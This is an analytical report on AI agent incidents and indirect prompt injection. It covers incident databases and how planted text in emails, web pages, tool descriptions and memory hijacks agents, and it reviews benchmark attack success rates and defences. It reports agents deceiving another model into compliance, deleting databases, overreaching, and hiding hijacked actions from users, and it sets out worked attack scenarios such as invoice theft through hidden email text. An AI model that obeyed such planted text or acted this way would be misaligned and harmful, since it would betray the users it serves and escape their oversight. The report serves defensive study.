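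The DataTalks.Club deletion is in the dataset, although Grigorev approved the command himself. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor interpretation of instructions may explain the database deletions better than any hidden aim. In an opinion piece for Sify, the columnist Satyen Bordoloi objects that the word "scheming" implies a human kind of intent, which is a reasonable complaint about cases like the DataTalks.Club deletion. He goes too far when he attributes all 698 incidents to failures of capability or permissions. In one incident, a coding agent asked another model to transcribe a video, was refused, and then got the model to comply by presenting the job as help for people with hearing impairments, which is hard to describe as a mistake.

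METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has a far smaller count because it includes only cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It lists 44 such cases, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception.

### The missing denominator

The CLTR figure that drew most attention was a 4.9-fold rise, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. More talk about AI does not account for all of it. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. But both comparisons measure what people wrote about AI, and the rise could also come from how much they used it. The number of reports depends on three things:

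reports = tasks × share of tasks that fail × share of failures that somebody reports

Suppose that in October people give agents 1 million tasks, 1 in 1,000 goes badly wrong, and people post about 1 in 20 of those failures. That makes 1,000 failures and 50 reports. By March, people give agents 10 million tasks, but the agents have improved and only 1 in 2,000 goes wrong. There are now 5,000 failures and, if people still post about 1 in 20, 250 reports. Reports have risen fivefold even though the failure rate per task has halved. If use had only doubled, the same rise in reports would mean that agents were failing two and a half times as often per task.

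These numbers are invented, and the real ones are not public. Rapid growth in use is plausible, since OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and several more capable coding models came out during the study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could reflect wider use or changed reporting. But even in the hopeful version of the example, five times as many people were affected by an incident. Someone deciding whether to use an agent needs the rate per task, while a regulator or an insurer also needs the total.

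Bordoloi makes the opposite error. He divides the 698 incidents by the 183,420 screened posts, gets 0.39%, and infers that AI systems show no scheming 99.61% of the time. But a model picked out those posts because they might describe misconduct, and many describe no real incident. They are therefore not a sample of AI use, and the percentage measures how strict the second filter was.

Later counts don't show a steady climb either. CLTR now runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which also relies on posts on X. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July and calls this a "record pace". Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data, gives the exact figures, 158 in June and 306 in July. July's total is below the 319 the study found for the month to 12 March. Either the number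 of cases fell by about half in the spring and then recovered, or the method changed. Either way, the "nearly double" claim depends on using June as the baseline.

### Under-reporting, publicity and duplicates

People probably report only a small share of failures, and that share differs from group to group. Developers inside companies often can't post transcripts, less technical users may not recognise what went wrong, and X attracts people who work in technology. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of failures is almost certainly higher than their count, but they cannot say by how much.

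General incident databases have gaps too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title across two of them. The AIAAIC repository had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both. Differences in how the databases word their titles may explain part of the small overlap, but each evidently misses many incidents.

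Companies also decide when their own incidents become public. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes six disclosures made at once. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI apparently knew for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before the incident became public. Such decisions affect any trend based on the date of first report, including the one in ROGUE-AI. Its count rose from 63 incidents for 2025 to 136 for January to October 2026. Incidents without an attacker accounted for most of the increase, rising from 13 to 77. Either wider use of agents or greater willingness to admit mistakes would produce that pattern.

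Publicity can inflate an incident count in two ways. First, many people may post about the same incident. The CLTR team removed the worst of this repetition by merging 112 posts about one deleted email inbox into a single incident. Second, a famous case may prompt people to post their own, and this effect is harder to remove. The final month of the study included both the DataTalks.Club loss and a widely shared dispute in which an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

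Some duplicates remained. The team counted five posts about Replit as five incidents, although two report the deletion of Lemkin's database and another is a follow-up to a separate case. Lemkin lost his data in July 2025, three months before the study period began, so the count partly reflects when people posted rather than when agents failed. A handful of such errors makes little difference to a total of 698. The registry, by contrast, can undercount, since it gives a campaign one record however many victims there are.

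### Questions the collections can answer

Kumar and colleagues say their registry cannot show how often incidents happen or whether they are increasing. They compare it to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which merges several reports of one event and carries the same warning. The registry is most useful for finding what safety tests leave out. In InjecAgent, a well-known test suite, text planted by an attacker triggers all 1,054 cases, whereas the registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker. The team discloses a conflict of interest, since its employer sells agent-security products.

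The CLTR collection is better suited to showing that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, since one well-documented transcript is enough to show this, however many times agents were used. The collection can also reveal a sudden cluster of similar reports within hours, long before a database entry appears, and so give investigators a reason to look.

ROGUE-AI also tests the reported causes of incidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran current models on them. Nearly every rebuilt case has a matched version without the hazard that the original report blamed. For Replit, the hazard was a set of software tests that used the live database. Models wiped the data in about half of the runs where the tests shared that database and in none of the 15 runs where they did not, which supports the reported cause. The result also depends on the model, since GPT-5.6-luna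 did no damage in 60 further runs.

Across all the rebuilt cases, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the hazard was absent. These rates are based on a known number of runs, but the researchers chose situations in which an agent had already failed or somebody had shown that one could. The chance of harm in ordinary use is presumably far lower, and we can't estimate it from any of the three collections.

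## How outside text takes control of an agent

Planted text was the most common cause of incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, but it caused only two of the incidents that harmed a real party. Researchers can easily demonstrate the attack because of how language models receive input. It has done little known damage so far, apparently because few criminals have put much effort into it.

### Why a model can take data for an instruction

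*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes hijacking as the latest form of an old security problem. If a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, an attacker can put commands in the data.

Most programs can keep their instructions separate from the text they process. A word processor that opens a file containing the sentence "delete everything" just displays it. A language model receives everything in one prompt, so a sentence anywhere in it can change what the model produces next. Labels and training make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction but don't rule it out. Even a model that spots the attack may follow the instruction. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) asked 13 models to summarize web pages containing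 planted instructions. In six of the 5,200 runs, the model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

A rule to ignore all instructions in outside content would make agents much less useful. If Dana, the office manager in the earlier example, writes "do what the engineer asks in this morning's email", she gives the email's instructions her authority. A coding agent has to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation. Some websites also address agents for honest reasons. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, opened a March 2026 report on these attacks with a note instructing AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in it. The note relies on the same weakness as the attacks, since it is also web page text meant to direct a model's behavior. The model has to judge from context which text has the user's authority, and it can make mistakes.

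### The first accounts, in 2022 and 2023

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text included an instruction to ignore his directions and produce a taunt instead, and the model followed it, even when he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection.

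SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless program builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into it, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL into the name field can make the database run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. He hoped language models would get a similar separation, but in April 2023 he added that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current architecture. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, still says that prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

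People exploited the weakness in public within days. A recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users got it to threaten to overthrow the president. The bot could only post, so the company suffered little more than embarrassment.

In these early cases the attacker typed directly to the model. In February 2023 Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the victim is a user who has typed nothing unusual. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot by putting instructions in the text of a web page.

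### How a hijacking unfolds

Suppose Dana has an AI assistant that reads her mailbox each morning, summarises the new messages and sends routine replies. An attacker who knows only her email address sends an ordinary-looking enquiry about a house extension. Below the visible text, the attacker adds a passage addressed to AI assistants, in white letters on a white background. The passage is worded as a company rule to send recent invoices to an outside address.

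The attack starts when Dana asks for her summary. The harness fetches the new messages and extracts their text regardless of colour, so the hidden passage enters the prompt with the rest. If the model treats the passage as a genuine rule, it proposes a search for invoices and then an email with the results attached. The harness adds Dana's mail token to both calls, and the mail service carries them out. Finally, the model writes the summary, which mentions an enquiry about an extension. Dana will not notice anything wrong unless she looks in her sent folder.

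The attack could have failed at several points. The mail service might have filtered the message as spam, the model might have ignored the passage or warned Dana about it, and the harness might have required her approval to email an unfamiliar address. But an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people for almost nothing, so the attack can be worthwhile even if many attempts fail.

### The confused deputy

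Computer scientists described this kind of failure long before language models. In 1988 Norm Hardy wrote about a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from one party and used it on behalf of another.

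Dana's assistant is in the same position. The mail service confirms that the token is valid and belongs to Dana, but it cannot detect that the request began with a stranger.

Attackers can also misuse an agent without planting text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports on a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant ran any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check whether the click was real. Another browser extension could forge a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on the mode that lets the assistant act without asking, this happened silently. The software around the model accepted a request from the wrong party, so an attack could work without the model misjudging any text.

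### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read private data, takes in content that outsiders can write, and has some way to send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, never receives the attacker's instruction, or cannot send the data out.

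People often grant all three without noticing. A mailbox provides them by itself, since it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and sends mail to anyone. Web browsing can send data out as well as bring it in, because requesting a page sends its address to the site's server, and an address can contain data. Users also tend to add connectors one at a time. Dana might link file storage in March and web search in May, each of which seems reasonable alone, without checking what the two allow together.

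The rule covers little besides data theft, but an agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files or make payments can do serious harm without sending out any private data. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, makes the more general point that the possible harm grows with the agent's privileges. He considers a browser assistant that can only summarise pages low-risk, but one that can send email, run commands or make payments a valuable target.

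### Entry points

| Where the text sits | Who can put it there | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, and often commenters or advertisers | Research, shopping, looking up an error message |
| Email, attachment or calendar invitation | Anyone with the user's address | Summaries, replies, scheduling |
| Code repository | Its owner, and on many public projects anyone who files a bug report | Fixing bugs, installing software |
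| Tool description | Whoever makes or runs the connector | The harness puts it in the prompt |
| Message from another agent | Whoever controls or has hijacked that agent | Shared work |
| Stored memory | The agent itself, after reading any of the above | The harness loads it in later sessions |

Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of the instructions they found planted on web pages as invisible to a human visitor. Over half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page. An agent doesn't receive these if its harness passes on only the page's text.

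Hidden text works in email too. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a Forcepoint laboratory test in which hidden text took control of an email summariser. The system had no protections, so the result confirms that the method works but is weak evidence about commercial products. The 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot demonstration is better evidence, because researchers used the same method to take control of a widely used product.

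Attacks through calendar invitations require even less from the victim. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026), an email-security company's study of criminal forums, shows a tool that plants instructions in a meeting agenda. The invitation appears in the recipient's calendar without anyone accepting it, and an assistant asked about the day's meetings may then read the agenda. Proofpoint also found criminals planning to put such instructions in online advertisements, which would place them on legitimate websites.

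A tool description reaches the model even in sessions where the agent never uses the tool. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a connector's description, which users would not normally see, could contain malicious instructions.

Agents that work together can pass an attack to each other. If a sub-agent reads a hostile web page and includes the page's instruction in its report, the main agent receives it from a source it has good reason to trust. CAISI tested whether an attacker could make an agent send personalised phishing emails to everyone its user was due to meet. If those people also used assistants, planted text could spread from one agent to the next. Agents sometimes adopt goals from each other without an attacker, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

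### How a poisoned memory outlasts the session

Suppose the hidden passage in Dana's email is instead an instruction to remember that copies of all invoices go to a certain "archive" address. The model calls its memory tool, the harness saves the note, and the session ends with nothing stolen. A month later Dana asks the assistant to invoice a client. The harness loads the saved notes into the prompt, and the assistant sends the attacker a copy, because the note looks like one of Dana's preferences.

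The note is more dangerous than the email because it no longer shows where it came from. The original instruction arrived as a tool result from an unknown sender, but the memory file lists it beside things Dana did ask for. Deleting the email or starting a new session leaves the note in place. Someone investigating the theft would find no hostile text in that day's transcript, only a saved preference, and would have to work out when and why the agent saved it. The private data and the hostile email also no longer have to be in the same session, so an assistant that read the email in March, when it had access to nothing valuable, could still leak something in May.

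In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text from an outside source could make ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. The Mac application then sent the contents of later conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI responded by blocking the route used to send out the data.

Compaction can have a similar effect within a single long session. If the summary restates a planted instruction without its source, the model will later read it as part of its task.

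### What people have found on live websites

A planted instruction on a live website shows that somebody wants to influence AI systems, but not that any agent obeyed it or that anyone lost anything. Reports on the subject often don't clearly distinguish these claims.

In the most systematic count, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found planted instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about one in 124,000. Site operators had placed 81% of the instructions themselves. Two services that scan internet-connected servers supplied further cases, bringing the total to 15,387.

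The largest group of these instructions, 8,469, was meant to make an AI system produce garbage, such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI filling in a form to include a telltale word. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt, and 157 contained harmful commands such as deleting a database. Many of the instructions evidently came from site owners trying to deter companies that scrape their pages. But the search relied on 3,963 known phrases, so it missed unusual wording and probably most other languages. A careful attacker could also hide an instruction from the archive's crawler by showing it only to AI agents.

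Google searched the same archive and reported similar results in April 2026. It found pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away. One page tried to send agents to another page that never finished loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, but Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying numbers, so the rise could amount to very few pages.

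Security companies, which sell protection against this kind of material, describe it in more alarming terms. Sewani presents ten live pages as evidence that attackers are actively using the method. One contains an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. He takes the exact amount and link as signs that the attack is ready for use, but the page might equally be a joke. Another contains a request for a poem about corn. He classes a third as an attempt to steal a secret key, but it also contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the term for the hidden answer in hacking contests, so it may well belong to a puzzle. Sewani concludes that every case ends in a real-world action, but his evidence is the pages themselves, and he names no agent that acted on one.

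The clearest criminal use in Unit 42's report is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which the team first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement, many of them in invisible text. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working against a live reviewing system.

### Sites that ask agents to pay

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two campaigns that were plainly meant to deceive. In the first, a site posed as documentation for a Python software library and filled its pages with search terms so an agent looking for help with an error would find it. Hidden text told the agent that a $3 developer licence would fix the error and gave it a payment link. The site also took payment in cryptocurrency, about 0.0012 ether, and returned a fake key. The visible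 page offered the same purchase to human developers. Zscaler found ten code repositories on GitHub that led to similar sites.

The second campaign used a fake site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It also used hidden text to instruct AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first in answers about DeBank.

Zscaler then tested 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. It gave an agent a payment tool with no spending limit and sent the agent to the first site. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No model accepted the DeBank imitation when the official site was available for comparison. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation in one setting and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", although they come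 from its own sandbox.

The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet is the nearest thing to evidence of a victim. It had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that the larger ones came from earlier scams. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, since a few dollars would set off no fraud alert and fit within most agents' spending limits. That is plausible, and victims would also be less likely to notice so small a charge, but it doesn't establish that any agent paid. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, says that the campaigns caused financial losses, but an AI system wrote that summary, and Zscaler's report doesn't support the claim.

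The companies' reports also overlap, which makes the activity look larger than it is. The $5,000 PayPal request appears in both Unit 42's and Sewani's lists. A site that tried to make agents buy running shoes was one of Unit 42's twelve cases in March and appeared again in July among the sites that Zscaler linked to the false software library. This repetition shows that the people behind the payment scam had been active for at least four months.

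### Documented harm and the market for tools

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost money or data because planted text hijacked an agent. That leaves the two cases in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, which is very few for a weakness that has been public since 2022. But the web searches cover only public pages, so they would miss a message like the one to Dana, and mailboxes are where assistants most often have access to private data.

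Criminals have been slow to use the method, and Proofpoint's researchers think this is because deceiving people still works so well that most have no reason to change. Google adds that AI systems used to be unreliable at carrying out a malicious action even after an attacker had taken control of them. Both companies expect this to change. Sellers on criminal forums already offer tools, for about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions.

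Some of these tools may not work. One puts its text in a part of a PDF that Proofpoint doubts an agent would read. The same file passed every scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, because it contained no malicious code. If Proofpoint is right about the incentives, attacks will increase once enough agents have access to mailboxes and payments, even if models become somewhat harder to fool.

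## How often hijacking succeeds and what defences change

Whether criminals take up hijacking depends partly on how often it works. Testers measure this by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. Published rates range from 0% to more than 90%, and Anthropic has reported both extremes for one model, Claude Opus 5. The rates vary so much because testers count different things and their attackers differ greatly in skill and patience.

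### What counts as an attempt

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants could see how the agent responded to a text before deciding whether to submit it to the judges. They submitted 67,634 texts, so 12.8% of submissions succeeded. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate of any model, but participants hijacked it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%).

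The gap between 0.5% and 35% comes from repeated attempts. Their small chances of success add up, as an agent's chances of making a mistake do over a long job. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are harder to hijack than others. Suppose that half of all scenarios can't be hijacked at all and that attempts succeed 10% of the time in the other half. The average is still 5%, but after 20 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 44% of scenarios. Tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 followed this pattern. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure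 would have been practically 100%. The 78.6% matches 11 out of 14 test cases, and Anthropic used 14 cases in a later version of this test, so all 200 attempts probably failed in three cases.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times. An attack that has worked once is also much more likely to succeed than a new one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude model, at least half worked again on the same model, compared with 0.5% to 1.3% of ordinary attempts on Claude models.

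An attacker who plans to email thousands of people can install the same assistant himself, search for a text that works, and send only that one. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the search takes about 200 attempts on average. The chance that the text then works against each recipient who uses that model may be closer to one in two. The per-attempt rate is therefore a better measure of how long the search takes than of how safe a given mailbox is.

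### A competition in hiding the hijack

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The British and American government AI institutes and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, helped organise it. In each scenario, an agent was doing an ordinary job, and the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a file or part of a web page.

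To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and then report to the user as if nothing had happened. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check urgent emails. An instruction planted in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Most agents log their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complex for people to check in practice.

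Because of this requirement, the headline rates mostly count hidden hijacks, although a hijack the agent admits to is still harmful if, for example, it has already sent an email. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also met the test for its final message in about 53% of those, giving a headline rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met that test in only about 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of all attempts, four times its headline rate.

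Hijacking attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that called tools such as mail or shopping services, 3.1% against agents operating a graphical interface and 2.5% against coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than general ability, which seems right, although 13 models are few for such a comparison.

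The researchers also tested how well attacks carry over between models by running 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Attacks carried over mainly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Developers therefore can't assume that an attacker will need a new attack for each product.

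Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text. That is reasonable for an average attacker, but a few skilled participants produced a large part of the successes, and a criminal group could hire people like them. Most models also ran without "thinking" (writing out their reasoning before acting), which may have made them easier to hijack. Kimi K2 was hijacked in 35% of the rerun attacks without thinking and 30% with it.

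An earlier competition, which Zou and colleagues described in 2025, drew 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. That is about 3.3%, almost the same as the 3.2% in 2026. The two rates are a poor guide to whether defences improved, because the 2025 competition did not require participants to hide the hijack and used different models and tasks. An overall rate also depends on how much time participants spend on the weakest models.

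### New attacks on an old test

In January 2025 CAISI published an experiment showing how quickly a good result can go out of date. It tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that researchers at ETH Zurich had built for testing agents. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time.

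CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in one simulated workplace and measured them on tasks they had set aside, so they could not tailor the attacks to the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in the three other simulated workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's set-up. The model had not changed since the first measurement, which was accurate but covered only old attacks.

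CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. As with Opus 4.6, independent attempts would have brought the second figure to nearly 100%, so something about some of the tasks must have made the attacks keep failing. The tasks also differed greatly in their consequences. Downloading and running a malicious program, which can give an attacker control of the computer, was among the tasks that often succeeded. Stealing files in bulk succeeded less often, but one success would do far more damage than many harmless emails.

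### Figures from late 2026

Gray Swan has turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that it runs on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which covers tests the company ran before releasing the model on 1 September, gives results for 1,804 of these attacks. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

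Even on this benchmark, figures from different months are hard to compare. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a figure of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, from that model's own system card. In the September card, the figure for Opus 5 is 4.8%. Anthropic had since added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report and changed some test conditions.

The benchmark uses fixed texts, which cannot adjust to a new model, so Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against older Claude models and then let it make 200 attempts in each scenario against newer ones. It also built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. All the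 models had thinking turned on.

| Model | First attacker | First attacker, with filter | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

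Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but much less safe against the stronger one, so a buyer who relied on the first result would have picked the model more vulnerable to the stronger attacker.

The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect the behaviour of another model. When a request triggers Anthropic's filter for cyberattack-related requests, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened with 95% of requests in the first test and about 64% in the second. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. The filter, a safeguard against one kind of misuse, had therefore sent many requests to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on the problem. The absence of hijacks may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, however, because the filter may have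 diverted the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test that gives the attacker more help than real conditions would. Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, and a real attacker who needed 200 attempts would risk detection. This argument is reasonable for a company's private system but weaker for a popular coding agent, which anyone can install and practise on unobserved.

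Progress is clearer for agents that use a graphical interface. Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%), whereas in February a single attempt against Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% chance of succeeding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), published in October, describes a similar improvement in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic had newer models by November, when *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the next system card.

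*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. These figures don't show whether GPT-6 Sol is safer than Fable 5.1, because the two models faced different attacks.

### Training models to rank their sources

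Developers train the model itself to resist hijacking by showing it many examples in which a web page or email contains an instruction, and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. The model learns to rank text from tools below the developer's rules and the user's request.

Such training has no downside for the user when it works, and it seems to account for much of the difference between developers. But it helps less when attackers adapt, as shown by the rise in attack success from 11% to 81% in CAISI's test. Even training aimed specifically at injection does not guarantee a good result. Meta built SecAlign 70B to resist injection, but in Gray Swan's competition it was among a group of open-weight models (which anyone can download) that were generally more vulnerable to rerun attacks than the Claude and GPT models.

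Training agents on more attacks may make them easier to hijack, as it did in research reported by Zorz. This could happen if most of the extra examples are copies of one attack, because a model might learn to recognise that attack and little else. If so, developers would gain more from a few hundred distinct attacks than from many thousands of similar ones.

The ranking is also difficult to apply to indirect attacks. A model can reject a user's attempt to overrule the developer by checking where the text comes from, but the source of an instruction in an email doesn't settle whether to follow it, because the user may have told the agent to do so. That probably explains part of the gap in OpenAI's figures. A model trained to ignore every instruction in outside text would get a perfect score in Gray Swan's competition but fail at tasks that require following such instructions. Attack success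 rates should therefore be reported with the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes, which Anthropic's injection results for Fable 5.1 do not include.

Newer models are not always better at resisting prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outside researchers found Mythos 5 and its safeguards less effective at blocking injection than before. Simula objects that Anthropic disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and says OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows similar declines. But Mythos 5 did better than the older Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Because results can differ between tests, a company that runs several can truthfully lead with the most flattering one.

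### Filters that flag suspect content

A filter, or classifier, is a second model that looks for signs of an attack. Anthropic uses two kinds. One inspects tool results before the agent acts on them, and might catch the hidden passage in an email to Dana. The other inspects the tool calls the agent proposes, and might catch the proposal to send her invoices to a stranger. Anthropic's coding products combine the two in a feature called auto mode.

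The filter on incoming text reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, and the first attacker's from 2.68% to 0.39%. It helped Sonnet 5 much less, reducing the stronger attacker's rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%. But the filter hardly changed the number of scenarios in which the stronger attacker eventually succeeded, and against Opus 5 that attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40. A filter of this quality makes the search for a successful attack several times longer, but does not stop an attacker who can keep trying.

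In 110 scenarios with a web browser, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode, which had both filters on. But Anthropic reused attacks that professional testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode. The sample is also too small to rule out that up to about 2.7% of such scenarios are vulnerable. This figure assumes that the scenarios are independent and comes from the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials.

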